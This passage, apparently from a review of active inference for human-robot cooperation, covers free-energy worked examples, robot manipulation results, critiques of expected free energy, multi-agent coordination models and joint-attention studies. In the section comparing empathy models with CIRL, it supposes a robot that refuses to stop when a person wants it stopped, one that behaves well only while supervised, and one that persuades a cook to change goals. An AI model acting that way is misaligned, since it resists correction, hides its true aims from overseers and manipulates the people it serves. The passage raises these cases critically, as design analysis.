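The divergence is the sum of new × ln(new ÷ old) over the possible contents. The misfit is the average of −ln(probability of a rattle), weighted by the new belief. For the box, this gives:

| Belief in pasta | Divergence from 50% | Misfit with the rattle | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
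| 80% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

A robot that ignores the rattle gets as bad a score, F, as one that jumps to certainty. The belief given by Bayes' rule has the lowest possible score, which equals the surprise of hearing a rattle, −ln 0.5. An agent that can only represent simplified beliefs approximates the Bayesian belief by minimising F.

### Action

A policy in active inference is usually a fixed sequence of actions. The agent scores each policy by its expected free energy, and lower scores are better:

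G = divergence of predicted from preferred observations + expected ambiguity

Ambiguity is how unpredictable an observation would be even to someone who knew the hidden state. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in a dark room, which reduces ambiguity because what the agent sees then depends on what is there.

Suppose the robot can open the box or look at a closed tin with a picture on it. Someone has stuck pictures on the tins at random, and 80 per cent of the pictures show pasta. Pasta and a picture of pasta look the same through the robot's camera.

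- If it opens the box, it predicts pasta or rice with probabilities (0.5, 0.5). The divergence from (0.9, 0.1) is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 0.51. The contents determine what the camera shows, so the ambiguity is 0 and G = 0.51.
- If it looks at the tin, it predicts (0.8, 0.2). The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = 0.04. The picture reveals nothing about the contents, so the ambiguity is the full uncertainty about the picture, −0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.50, and G = 0.54.

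The robot opens the box, even though it is less likely to see pasta that way. The standard scheme converts the scores into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, using −G as the value, which gives the box only 51 per cent and the tin 49. Da Costa and colleagues' agent takes the most likely action. Maisto and colleagues' agents first multiply the scores by a number that represents confidence, then choose at random according to the resulting probabilities. If that number were 100, the robot would open the box about 97 per cent of the time.

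### What robots have done with it

According to Lanillos and colleagues' survey, by 2021 researchers had used active inference to locate robots from laser readings, control humanoids and robot arms, help robots navigate and cope with faults, and give a robot a version of the mirror test for self-recognition. *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025) describes a controller for a seven-joint arm that uses raw camera images and joint readings and adapts when a person interferes.

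In many of these controllers, the designer builds the goal into the model as an attractor instead of having the robot compare policies. The attractor pulls the robot's belief about its arm towards the target position. The motors then move the arm to reduce the gap between the joint angles predicted from that belief and those measured by the sensors.

Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, combined such a controller with a model that chooses among skills such as moving, picking and placing. They tested it in simulated homes, where a wheeled robot with an arm had to tidy up five objects, move groceries in and out of a fridge, or set a table with items from a closed drawer and a closed fridge. It completed 66.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 54.7 per cent for the best reinforcement learning baseline. It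 did only slightly better than the baseline at tidying (72.5 against 71 per cent) but much better at setting the table (50 against 29 per cent).

The baseline had trained for 100 million steps on each of seven skills, while Pezzato and colleagues tuned their skills by hand over a few trials. Their robot also had a map of the floor and knew whether drawers and doors were open. An object within 15 centimetres of the gripper snapped into it, and the robot could try another angle when a grasp failed. The comparison shows that a system of this kind can compete on a demanding benchmark, but not how much of the improvement came from active inference. It also provides little evidence about information seeking, because the robot knew from the start where each object was.

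*Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025) notes that most active inference experiments are still done in simulation and that few combine exploring with reaching a destination in the real world. Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten (2025), in *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent*, compared an active inference agent with a classical controller on a robot navigation task. Their agent arrived later but learned a better model of how the robot moves, which would be more useful to a robot that makes many trips than to one that makes only one.

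In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) used a real robot arm to move coloured balls between a dish, a pot and a pan, and to open and close the pot. They gave the robot a picture of the desired result. It succeeded in 70.7 per cent of 164 trials, while a diffusion policy, a common method of imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 24.4 per cent. But on a standard simulated benchmark, the overall success rates were 37.5 and 34.8 per cent, and the active inference robot never switched the light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did about half the time.

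### The cost of planning

Planning far ahead takes a lot of computation here too, because the number of policies grows quickly with their length. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that the agent stop evaluating a policy once its score becomes much worse than the best one found so far, as people seem to do when they foresee a large loss. They acknowledge that this is not enough for long plans and point to models with several levels, where one higher-level choice covers many small steps.

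Fujii and Murata's robot does something similar. From demonstrations, it learned 64 "abstract actions", each 50 time steps long, and a network that predicts the result of each one without simulating the steps in between. Scoring all 64 took 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 when the robot simulated every step. But the network made mistakes about situations that the demonstrations did not cover. In one case it predicted red balls on a dish and in a pan when there was only a blue ball. The robot also plans just one abstract action ahead, so the experiment does not show that the method works for a task like cooking a meal.

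The objection that active inference scales poorly is therefore fair, but it applies to POMDPs in general. Laidlaw and colleagues had to combine a neural network with tree search to play their Minecraft assistance game, and researchers have used both tools in active inference too.

### Reward with a bonus for information

It is possible to rewrite expected free energy so that it looks much more familiar:

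−G = expected reward + expected information gain

The reward for an observation is the logarithm of its preferred probability. *Active Inference with People* (2026) points this out while describing a method for choosing the next question in an experiment. The reward is ln 0.9 = −0.11 for seeing pasta and ln 0.1 = −2.30 for seeing rice, a difference of about 2.2. The information gain is how much the robot expects to learn about the hidden state.

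| Policy | Expected reward | Information gain | −G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the box | −1.20 | 0.69 | −0.51 |
| Look at the tin | −0.54 | 0 | −0.54 |

On reward alone, the robot would look at the tin. Rewards can also be translated into preferences. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) does this for any reward function by making the preferred probability of each state proportional to exp(β × reward). This raises the question of what active inference adds.

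Its supporters answer that the bonus makes agents explore and follows from the theory, so no one has to add it separately. But an optimal robot in an ordinary POMDP also seeks information when it leads to more reward later, as the robot in an assistance game does. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) explains that the standard active inference agent plans as if it will learn nothing from its future observations, so without a bonus it would undervalue looking in the cupboard before deciding what to cook. The bonus partly makes up for this. Wei proves an upper bound on how much reward the agent can lose compared with the optimal policy, and the bound is smaller with the bonus. The proof assumes that preferences are strong enough to keep the agent on task, and a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller loss in every case.

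If preferences are too weak, information can distract the agent. Suppose a drawer holds one of eight equally likely spices. The recipe needs none of them, and the robot has no preference about which it sees. Opening the drawer still has an information gain of ln 8, or about 2.1, almost as much as the difference between seeing pasta and seeing rice. An optimal reward-maximising robot would leave the drawer shut.

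A designer can prevent this by making the preferences stronger. Fujii and Murata gave their robot arm the goal of moving a blue ball from a pan to a dish, and closed a pot so that the robot could not know whether there was a red ball inside. The robot moved the blue ball when they set the strength of its preferences to 100, but opened the pot when they set it to 0.0001. They chose the strength by hand, compared only these two actions, and did not test whether exploring helped the robot finish a task.

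The standard scheme can also choose the wrong first action when the agent plans more than one step ahead. To choose its next action, the agent adds up exp(−G) over all the policies that begin with it, including those it would never want to complete. Suppose one cupboard leads to policies with G scores of 1 and 9, and another to two policies that score 1.5. The sums are 0.37 and 0.45, so the agent goes to the second cupboard, even though the best policy starts at the first. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that this scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only when the agent plans one step ahead. A newer version, sophisticated inference, assumes that the agent will choose the best available action at each later step. It maximises reward over any finite number of steps if the preferences are concentrated entirely on the most rewarding states. Wei notes that this version already takes into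 account what the agent will learn, so when the state is partly hidden, the bonus can again make the agent collect more information than the task needs.

### Where expected free energy comes from

Supporters often present expected free energy as variational free energy extended into the future. If an agent must minimise free energy, they argue, it should choose the actions that it expects to lead to the least free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that this does not follow. In the perception table, a belief costs more the further it moves from the old one. If the agent applies the same formula to future observations, learning something becomes a cost. They call the resulting score the free energy of the future, and find that

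expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

In the example, the free energy of the future is 1.20 for the box and 0.54 for the tin, so a robot that minimised it would look at the tin. Millidge and colleagues conclude that expected free energy contains an information term because it was defined to include one. They do not dispute that the term is useful, but their conclusion undercuts the argument that it is less arbitrary than the exploration bonuses other researchers add to a reward.

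They propose a replacement that measures how far the agent's whole prediction, of states and observations together, is from what it wants. The new measure has a clearer justification and the same information term, but it no longer penalises ambiguity. The box would score 0.51 and the tin 0.04, so the robot would again prefer the picture of pasta.

Defenders of the original score derive it differently. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) accepts that the two quantities are "fundamentally different" despite their similar form. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston argues that systems that keep returning to a steady state will appear to minimise expected free energy. Wei points out that one derivation of this kind assumes that an agent's future actions are as unpredictable as its future observations, and that nobody knows whether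 real environments satisfy this assumption. Even if they do, a description of how stable systems appear to behave gives an engineer little reason to build a robot that calculates the score.

Critics also say that the wider free energy principle is untestable. If everything that persists behaves as if it minimises free energy, no living thing could be a counterexample. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues separate the principle, which they say follows from assumptions about living systems, from a "process theory" about how the brain minimises free energy. The process theory predicts patterns of brain activity that experiments can check. The researchers cite a brain-imaging study that tested one of its predictions about dopamine. This is a good defence of the process theory, but a failed prediction would count only against that theory and not against the principle.

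People can still examine the principle's mathematics. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues did so for linear systems in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) and found an ambiguity in the equations that describe how a system's most likely state changes. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel replied in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), accepting the results as accurate but denying that they undermine the principle. Designers don't need to settle this dispute to test whether a robot finds the pasta, so they can largely ignore it.

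### Who chooses the preferences

A more serious problem for a robot that helps people is that someone has to specify C. *A Factor Graph Description of Deep Temporal Active Inference* compares the generative model of an organism, which starts with its DNA, with that of an artificial agent, which a scientist or engineer has to write. Writing down preferences therefore raises the same difficulty as writing down a reward function. Few people could say whether 0.9 or 0.92 describes what they want, but such a small difference can change what the robot does. If its preference for seeing pasta were 0.92 instead of 0.9, the box would score 0.61 and the tin 0.57, and the robot would look at the tin.

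Showing a robot the desired outcome can be easier than writing a reward function. Fujii and Murata's robot needs only a picture of the finished scene as its goal. But it scores an action by the squared difference between the predicted image and the goal image, which gives a patch of table the same weight as a patch of ball of the same size. A picture also leaves out anything the camera cannot see, such as whether the robot kept a sample container sealed on the way to the cabinet.

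The tin illustrates another weakness of preferences over observations. The robot avoids the tin only because its model treats the contents as hidden and the picture as random noise. If the designer added the picture to the hidden states, the camera would show the hidden state accurately, the ambiguity would disappear, and G would fall from 0.54 to 0.04. A more complete model would thus lead the robot to look at pictures of food, much as a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues also describe a version with preferences over hidden states, in which a picture of pasta need not count as pasta. The designer must then ensure that the hidden states include what the person cares about.

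The robot might instead prefer to observe a satisfied cook. In that case, A has to specify how a satisfied cook behaves, so it must include a model of the human.

Another reply is that the agent can learn its preferences. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues discuss agents that start without knowing which states are rewarding and find out from experience. But to learn a person's preferences, a robot needs evidence from that person, and the theory's definition of a preference does not make that evidence easier to interpret. In Friston's steady-state argument, a system's preferences are the states it keeps returning to, so a cook who burns the rice every evening would count as preferring burnt rice. Separating what people want from the mistakes they make, the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, is as hard here as in inverse reinforcement learning.

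A designer can also make the goal a hidden state that the agent infers from its observations, as Maisto and colleagues do for two agents with a joint task. The designer then doesn't need to know which goal is right, but still has to list the possible goals and give the agents a preference for achieving the right one.

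## How two active inference agents settle on one goal

Two people carrying a table can often agree on where to put it down without talking, because each can tell which way the other is heading. Maisto and colleagues model this kind of agreement as interactive inference. Each agent infers the pair's goal from its partner's movements and chooses its own movements partly to inform its partner.

### The maze with two buttons

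The maze has 21 squares. A grey agent and a white agent start on opposite sides. The central square has a red button on one side and a blue button on the other. The agents succeed if both end up at the same button. Each agent can reach either button in three moves through the centre or five around the edge.

An agent's hidden state has three parts: its own position, its partner's position and the joint goal. There are four possible joint goals (both red, both blue, and the two ways of pressing one each), which makes 21 × 21 × 4 = 1,764 hidden states. At each step, an agent does the following:

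1. It observes both positions and receives its partner's last action.
2. It updates its belief about the joint goal.
3. It scores 25 plans, each covering both agents' moves, by their expected free energy.
4. It picks a plan at random, favouring those with better scores, and makes its own next move.

In step 2, the model treats an agent's position as a clue to where it is going. The chance that an agent is heading for red is its distance from blue divided by the sum of its distances from the two buttons. On the outer square next to the red button, an agent is three times as far from blue as from red, so the chance is 75 per cent. A partner that started with even odds on "both red" and "both blue" and put this figure into Bayes' rule would be 75 per cent sure of "both red". In the central square, the distances are equal, so the partner learns nothing. The model also gives these clues less weight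 when an agent is already confident about the goal.

### Agreeing without a leader

In the first simulation, both agents start out considering red and blue equally likely, and they play 100 trials. The short routes to the two buttons have the same score at first. If both agents chose at random, they would match half the time, but sometimes one follows the other. Each agent carries its final belief into the next trial, capped at 70 per cent so that the belief can still change. Once the agents have settled on a colour, they tend to keep to it.

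Maisto and colleagues occasionally reset the white agent's belief to the opposite colour. The pair usually failed at first because both agents now had firm beliefs and neither followed the other, but they agreed again within one or a few trials. Across 100 runs of 15 trials each, the agents began with identical beliefs, moved apart as they tried different guesses, and then came to agree. After that, the pairs succeeded almost every time.

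The agents also find out after each trial whether they succeeded, so they might have learned to coordinate by trial and error alone. Maisto and colleagues tested this by rerunning the simulation with positions that carried no information about goals. Success fell sharply, the agents kept switching between buttons, and their beliefs did not converge. The researchers acknowledge that giving more weight to success and failure might have improved these results. The control therefore shows that watching the partner helps in this model, but agents might still be able to coordinate without it.

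The two agents in this simulation have no preference between the colours, so they only need to agree on one, like two people in a corridor deciding which side to pass on. The simulation does not include the harder problem of agents with different preferences, such as a cook and a robot that favour different dinners.

### A leader who takes the long way round

In the second simulation, the white agent is a leader that knows only red counts. Its belief starts out split evenly between "both red" and "I press red and my partner presses blue", so nothing the follower does can make it press blue. The follower knows only that their choices must match.

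If the leader takes the short route, it does not reveal its goal until its last move, because the central square is equally close to both buttons. The long route takes two extra moves but indicates the red button much earlier. Over 100 repetitions, the leader strongly favoured the long route in the first five trials. By the tenth trial, it was more likely to take the short one, because the follower had become fairly sure of the goal. People leading a partner through a similar maze also take the short route mainly when they think the partner already knows the goal.

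The leader behaves much like a pedagogic human. It knows its own goal but is uncertain whether its partner will press red, and the model stores that uncertainty as part of the joint goal. The term in expected free energy that normally makes an agent seek information therefore also favours informing the partner. When the researchers removed that term, the leader took the long route significantly less often and the pair's success rate grew more slowly.

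Neither the maze model nor CIRL needs a separate incentive to teach, which Maisto and colleagues see as an advantage of their model. But the control simulation shows how much the maze model depends on a hand-written rule connecting positions to goals.

### Separate beliefs about oneself and the partner

In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) object that interactive inference assumes both agents have the same goal. Partners often have different goals that fit together, as when one person cooks and the other lays the table. They also object that Maisto and colleagues tailored the model to a task in which an agent's location reveals its goal. In many tasks, location doesn't reveal the goal. For example, a cook standing at the sink could be about to fill a pan, wash a lettuce or rinse a knife.

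Their alternative gives an agent a theory of mind, the ability to understand that others may have different knowledge and goals. The agent keeps its own beliefs about itself and the world separate from what it thinks its partner believes. If a robot has moved the pasta while the cook was out, it can represent both the pasta's new place and the cook's belief that it is still in the old one. It can then predict that the cook will open the wrong cupboard. The agent plans as follows:

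1. It predicts what its partner will do, given what it thinks the partner believes and wants.
2. For each likely action, it works out how the world would change and scores its own possible responses.
3. It predicts what it would observe after both have acted.
4. It predicts what its partner would observe, and what the partner would then believe.
5. It repeats this for later time steps, then works backwards through the resulting tree to choose its next action.

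Pitliya and colleagues tested the method on a three-by-three grid, pairing an agent that had a theory of mind with one that did not. In the first task, the agents had to swap places between opposite corners, and both would get permanently stuck if they entered the same square. Two agents without a theory of mind both headed for the centre and got stuck. In the mixed pair, the agent with a theory of mind predicted that its partner would take the centre and went around it.

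In the second task, both agents knew about one apple in a corner, and other squares might also contain apples. Without a theory of mind, both went to the known apple and one got nothing. With one, an agent left the known apple to its partner, explored another square and found an apple there.

These tests provide little evidence about whether modelling a partner's *beliefs* helps. Both agents could see each other's location, and in the apple task they started with the same knowledge, so neither task began with a false belief to detect. In the first task, the ordinary agents also expected their partner to move at random, so they assigned only a one in four chance to it moving from its corner to the centre. An agent that simply expected its partner to take the shortest path would also have avoided the collision. Pitliya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect statistics over many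 runs, and that the agent already knew its partner's goal. A robot would need an additional method to discover what a cook wants.

The agent also scores outcomes by its own preferences. It goes around the centre because getting stuck would be bad for it, and it would do the same even if it placed no value on its partner's success.

### Predicting a partner and caring about one

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separate prediction from concern. Their agents predict what a partner will do and then score each of their own actions by

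(1 − λ) × score of the outcome for the agent + λ × score of the outcome for the partner

The empathy parameter λ ranges from 0, where an agent considers only itself, to 1, where it considers only its partner. Albarracin and colleagues use "empathy" in this narrow sense, which does not involve sharing another's feelings.

The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, an agent with empathy λ values its options as follows:

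| Partner's choice | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3(1 − λ) + 3λ = 3 | 5(1 − λ) + 0λ = 5 − 5λ | λ is above 0.4 |
| Defect | 0(1 − λ) + 5λ = 5λ | 1(1 − λ) + 1λ = 1 | λ is above 0.2 |

An agent has to care more about its partner to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector. Cooperating with a defector loses the agent 1 point and gains its partner 4, while cooperating with a cooperator loses the agent 2 and gains its partner 3. An agent that cares enough to cooperate with a cooperator will therefore also cooperate with a partner that always defects.

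The simulated agents choose with some randomness, so cooperation rises gradually. The table shows how often both agents cooperated over 100 rounds when they had the same λ. In one version, the agents learned about their partner as they played, including how much the partner cared about them. In the other, they used a fixed rule to predict the partner's behavior from past moves.

| λ of both agents | Fixed rule | Learning about the partner |
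|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Learning helped the agents cooperate near the threshold but did not replace concern. When both agents had λ = 0, they never both cooperated, with or without learning. In pairs with λ = 0.6 that learned in the same way, both agents cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds.

An agent that cared about its partner did badly when the partner did not care about it. When an agent with λ = 0.6 played one with λ = 0, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it earned 4.99 points less per round. In another test, the caring agent kept cooperating with a partner that always defected, even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly. Agents in the model cannot reduce their λ when a partner takes advantage of them, and Albarracin and colleagues propose adding this ability as a next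 step.

The single-round table explains most of these results. At λ = 0, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so a better prediction of the partner's move would not change what an agent does if it looks only one round ahead. The comparison between pairs with and without concern used agents that look only one round ahead.

Prediction matters more to an agent that looks further ahead. Suppose a wholly selfish agent faces tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies its partner's last move, and tit-for-tat is about to cooperate. Defecting twice would earn the agent 5 + 1 = 6 points, while cooperating and then defecting would earn 3 + 5 = 8. It should cooperate now, and if it plans again each round, it will keep cooperating. Albarracin and colleagues found a similar effect in agents with λ = 0.3, whose rate of cooperation with tit-for-tat rose from 47 to 95 per cent when they planned two rounds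 ahead instead of one. They accept that patient self-interest may explain some of the cooperation they attribute to λ.

A selfish robot assistant might cooperate only while its owner could reward or punish it, so its good behaviour under supervision would not reveal its λ.

### How this differs from CIRL

In CIRL, the robot's objective is the human's reward by definition. The robot has λ = 1 and the human has λ = 0, so both try to maximise the human's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, these values would give the human 5 points and the robot 0. Albarracin and colleagues call that exploitation, but it is what CIRL's designers want from a machine with no interests of its own. If the robot's points stand for something people care about, such as keeping its battery charged, a CIRL designer would include that in the human's reward.

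A robot with λ below 1 can overrule a person even when it knows what they want. Suppose stopping the robot is worth 10 points to the person and −20 under the robot's own preferences. With λ = 0.6, the robot values stopping at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so it carries on. A CIRL robot that knew the same facts would stop. CIRL robots can also fail to stop, but because of errors about the human's reward or behaviour.

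In interactive inference, the robot can also change what the person is aiming for. Suppose a cook leans slightly towards white sauce and gives "we are making red sauce" a probability of 40 per cent, while the robot gives it 70 per cent. The robot moves first and reaches for the tomatoes. If the cook updates the way Maisto and colleagues' agents do, but with the step probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 from the cupboard example, the cook's belief in red sauce rises to

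(0.4 × 0.88) ÷ (0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.12) = 0.83

If the cook moves first and reaches for the cream, the same calculation makes the robot 76 per cent sure of white sauce. The sauce therefore depends on who acts first, and a robot may well be faster than a cook. In CIRL, the cook can learn what the robot believes from its move, but the move is not evidence about which sauce the cook wants, because the cook already knows.

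That assumption fits badly when the cook has not thought about sauce. Interactive inference can represent a goal that neither partner has settled yet, which is closer to how people often decide on dinner. But it doesn't separately measure whether the result is good for the cook. In Maisto and colleagues' first simulation, any match counts as a success, so a cook and a robot that agreed on red sauce would have succeeded even if the cook would have enjoyed white more.

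A designer can make the two approaches more alike by giving the robot even starting odds and letting the person lead, roughly as in the second maze simulation. The remaining difference is that the follower in that simulation still counts a match on blue as a success, even though the leader does not. This has no effect in the maze, because the leader never presses blue. It could matter in a kitchen, where a robot that is satisfied by any agreement could get one by persuading the cook to change goals.

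These differences do not come from the mathematics of active inference. Albarracin and colleagues concede that their result is "not a peculiarity of the free-energy formulation". Any system that separates its prediction of a partner from the weight it gives the partner's outcomes should produce the same result, and they mention related results in CIRL. Their agents choose actions directly from the game's points, so the prior preferences in their generative models do not affect the choice.

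They argue that active inference still gives an agent a common scale for weighing its own preferences, its partner's welfare and the value of information. They say a different kind of Bayesian agent would need curiosity and concern for its partner added as separate design choices. But an optimal POMDP agent already seeks information when doing so raises its expected reward, and someone has to choose λ in their model too. In either framework, a designer has to decide whose preferences count and by how much, which is what matters to a person using the robot.

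### Tests with robots and people

Maisto, Pitliya, Albarracin and their colleagues tested their models only on simulated agents. So did Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021), in *Resonating Minds*, although they had cooperation with people in mind. Their agents cook soup together in a simulation based on the video game *Overcooked*. Each agent infers what its partner intends and moves its own intention part of the way towards it:

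new belief = own belief + susceptibility × (partner's inferred belief − own belief)

Suppose an agent is 80 per cent inclined to make tomato soup and thinks its partner is 10 per cent inclined to. If the agent's susceptibility is 0.5, its inclination falls to 45 per cent. It then checks which actions are possible and chooses one.

When both agents knew the orders, this mechanism made little difference. When only one did, it recovered most of the score the pair had lost in four of the five kitchens. The best leaders had a susceptibility of 0 or 0.1, and the best followers had one between 0.2 and 0.9. Pairs did badly if both agents had high susceptibility, because each kept abandoning its own plan for its partner's.

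The method is also fast. In a second version of the game, the simulation took 0.02 seconds per step, compared with 56 seconds for a method that searches for the best joint plan. The faster agents had a similar success rate, 89 per cent against 92, but needed 61 steps on average instead of 37. The comparison somewhat favours them, because the researchers tried every combination of susceptibilities and reported the best one for each task. Pöppel and colleagues argue that speed will matter with people, who would take several actions while a slow planner was still computing its response to the first, but they did not test this.

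Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology has come closest to a real test. Their robots use a neural network that learns movement patterns by minimising free energy, with the divergence term multiplied by a number w. A higher w makes the robot hold more firmly to its expectations. In the rattling-box example, the robot's belief in pasta after the rattle would be 80 per cent at w = 1, 59 per cent at w = 4 and 94 per cent at w = 0.5.

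*Leading or Following?* (Wirkuttis and Tani, 2021) found that two simulated robots imitated each other most successfully when one had strong beliefs about its intended actions and the other had weak ones. *Turn-Taking Mechanisms in Imitative Interaction* (Wirkuttis, Ohata and Tani, 2023) examined whether changing w during the interaction could make the robots swap these roles, again in simulation. *Investigation of the Sense of Agency in Social Cognition* (2020) gives a practical reason for relying on simulation. When a robot used vision, the network needed too much computation to keep up with a live partner, so the researchers used recorded movements.

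Two studies from the group did include a person. *A Hybrid Human-Neurorobotics Approach to Primary Intersubjectivity via Active Inference* (Chame, Ahmadi and Tani, 2020) presents a program in which a person and a virtual robot share control of a movement, and illustrates it with a case study. *Human-Robot Kinaesthetic Interaction Based on Free Energy Principle* (Sawada, Ohata and Tani, 2023) used a real humanoid robot. While the robot was moving its arms in one of the patterns it had learned, an experimenter took hold of them and tried to guide it into another. The experimenter had to use more force when w was high, and also when the robot had not learned the change of pattern in training.

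Sawada and colleagues write that there are still few studies of human–robot interaction based on the free energy principle, and they describe an earlier experiment from their own group as preliminary. Their results show that a person can physically feel a robot's confidence in its own plan. This could help people sense when the robot disagrees, but it could also make the robot tiring to correct. In this experiment, the person was an experimenter who had already decided which pattern to bring about, and the main measurement was force. The experiment therefore does not test whether a person and a robot that both start undecided would agree on a goal, or whether the person would be happy with it.

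## Joint attention between people and robots

The agents in the button maze always see each other's position, so each knows its partner has seen its moves. A robot in a kitchen can't assume the cook is watching. If it reaches for the tomatoes to suggest red sauce while the cook is looking for a spoon, the cook learns nothing from the gesture. People usually avoid this problem by making sure they are attending to the same thing.

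Tomasello and Carpenter (2007) define joint attention as an experience that two people have at once while "knowing together that they are doing this". Suppose a pan starts to hiss. If the cook and the robot both turn to it without noticing each other, they are only looking at the same thing. If the robot turns to see what the cook is looking at, it has followed the cook's gaze, but the cook may not know that. They attend jointly once the cook glances back at the robot and each can tell that the other has seen the pan. Carpenter (2016) classes the first two cases as merely parallel attention.

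"Knowing together" seems to lead to an endless chain, in which I see that you see that I see, and so on. Carpenter doubts that one-year-olds reason like this and suggests that joint attention comes from communication, which can be as simple as a meaningful look between two people.

Robotics researchers often use "joint attention" more loosely. In *Investigating joint attention mechanisms through spoken human–robot interaction*, Staudte and Crocker (2011) use it for cases where one individual follows another's gaze to an object and perhaps infers what the other means to refer to. They keep "shared attention" for the richer case in which one person deliberately directs another's gaze.

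### How infants come to share attention

According to Tomasello and colleagues, infants gradually develop the skills of sharing goals and attention over their first 14 months. By nine months, they show objects to other people. By 12 months, they also point, sometimes to share their interest and sometimes to tell an adult something useful. One-year-olds also take account of what an adult already knows. In experiments that Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007) describe, an adult reacted excitedly towards an object. Infants took the excitement to be about that object if it was new to the adult, but looked around the room for something else if the adult already knew it.

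Chimpanzees also follow gaze, and they can tell what others see. Tomasello and Carpenter studied three young human-raised chimpanzees and found that they followed gaze much as human infants do. But the chimpanzees hardly ever looked at a person just to share interest in something. Three animals are too few to establish what a species can do, although the result fits the researchers' earlier comparisons.

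Tomasello and Carpenter argue that joint attention gives people the common ground they need to form shared goals. They cite an experiment in which an adult stopped partway through a joint task. Children aged 18 and 24 months tried to get the adult to rejoin, while three chimpanzees never did and mostly tried to finish the task alone. The children seem to have regarded the task as something they were doing with the adult. But the experiment did not vary joint attention, so it can't show that shared goals grow out of it. Tomasello and Carpenter say only that "perhaps" they do.

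The primatologist Christophe Boesch disagrees about the apes, arguing from observations of wild chimpanzees that they hunt cooperatively. Tomasello and Carpenter reply that each chimpanzee may be pursuing its own goal and reacting to what the others do. If Boesch is right, animals can have a joint goal without sharing attention the way human infants do, and a robot might be able to as well.

### What the robot has to do

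Huang and Thomaz, in *Effects of Responding to, Initiating and Ensuring Joint Attention in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), break an episode of joint attention into five steps. If a robot wants to show a cook that a pan is boiling over, they work like this:

1. The robot and the cook become aware of each other.
2. The robot turns to the pan, and points or speaks.
3. The cook looks at the pan.
4. The robot glances between the cook and the pan to check. If the cook is looking elsewhere, it tries a bigger gesture or a sound.
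5. Both attend to the pan and carry on, and the robot checks again from time to time.

The robot therefore needs to respond when the cook starts an episode of joint attention, start one itself, and make sure that it has worked. Infants acquire these skills in much the same order. Huang and Thomaz, citing the psychologists Mundy and Newell, note that infants who point often look back and forth between the object and the adult.

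All this depends on detecting where a person is looking. That was the hardest part for Huang and Thomaz, whose robot, Simon, was a humanoid upper body with a movable head and eyes. The eye tracker they tried required people to keep too still, so they had people point with a marked piece of paper instead. They programmed Simon to recognise the marker and a small set of phrases. When Simon started an episode, it followed a script listing what to point at, what to say and what response to expect.

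### A robot that looks where people point

To test responding to joint attention, Huang and Thomaz asked 20 students to teach Simon the colours and names of three objects. With ten of the students, Simon looked at an object when the student pointed to it or used a label Simon had learned. With the other ten, Simon kept looking at the student. In both groups, Simon's ears blinked when it heard speech.

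| Average per student | Responsive robot | Unresponsive robot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors while teaching | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Steps before recovering from errors | 4.0 | 22.6 | – |
| Redundant labels | 2.8 | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| Requests for confirmation | 4.5 | 9.8 | 1.2 |

The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within a group, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Huang and Thomaz report all four differences as highly significant, but their test statistics are too large to follow from their averages and standard deviations. A recalculation from those figures supports the differences in errors and confirmations but not the one in redundant labels. The recovery figures provide little evidence because only two students with the responsive robot made any errors.

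The errors arose when Simon misheard a student or failed to recognise the pointer. Students could see this when Simon was responsive, because it did not turn to an object whose label it had missed. Students with the unresponsive robot often taught too fast and did not notice that it had fallen behind. Some said they felt ignored. The benefit may therefore have come from receiving any feedback at all, and a light beside each object might have worked as well. Huang and Thomaz ask a similar question about a robot that responds by flashing its ears.

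Fifteen people watched and ranked videos made to test how a robot, Simon, could ensure joint attention. In one scene, Simon is about to present a poster when its listener walks away to take a phone call. In another, it has a message for a man who has just spilt his coffee. In the third, it gives someone directions. The versions of each scene differed in whether Simon waited for the person's attention and whether it looked back to check. When asked which version they would choose for a robot, 14 of the 15 people picked the one with the most checking in the first two scenes, and 13 did in the third. One person complained of "unnecessary head turns".

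The preference is strong, but the study did not measure whether a real listener would remember more. It also did not isolate the effect of initiating joint attention, because Simon initiated it in every version. It is still unclear how often a robot should check that its listener is paying attention, since a cook might soon tire of a robot that looks up after every sentence.

### Robot gaze that runs ahead of speech

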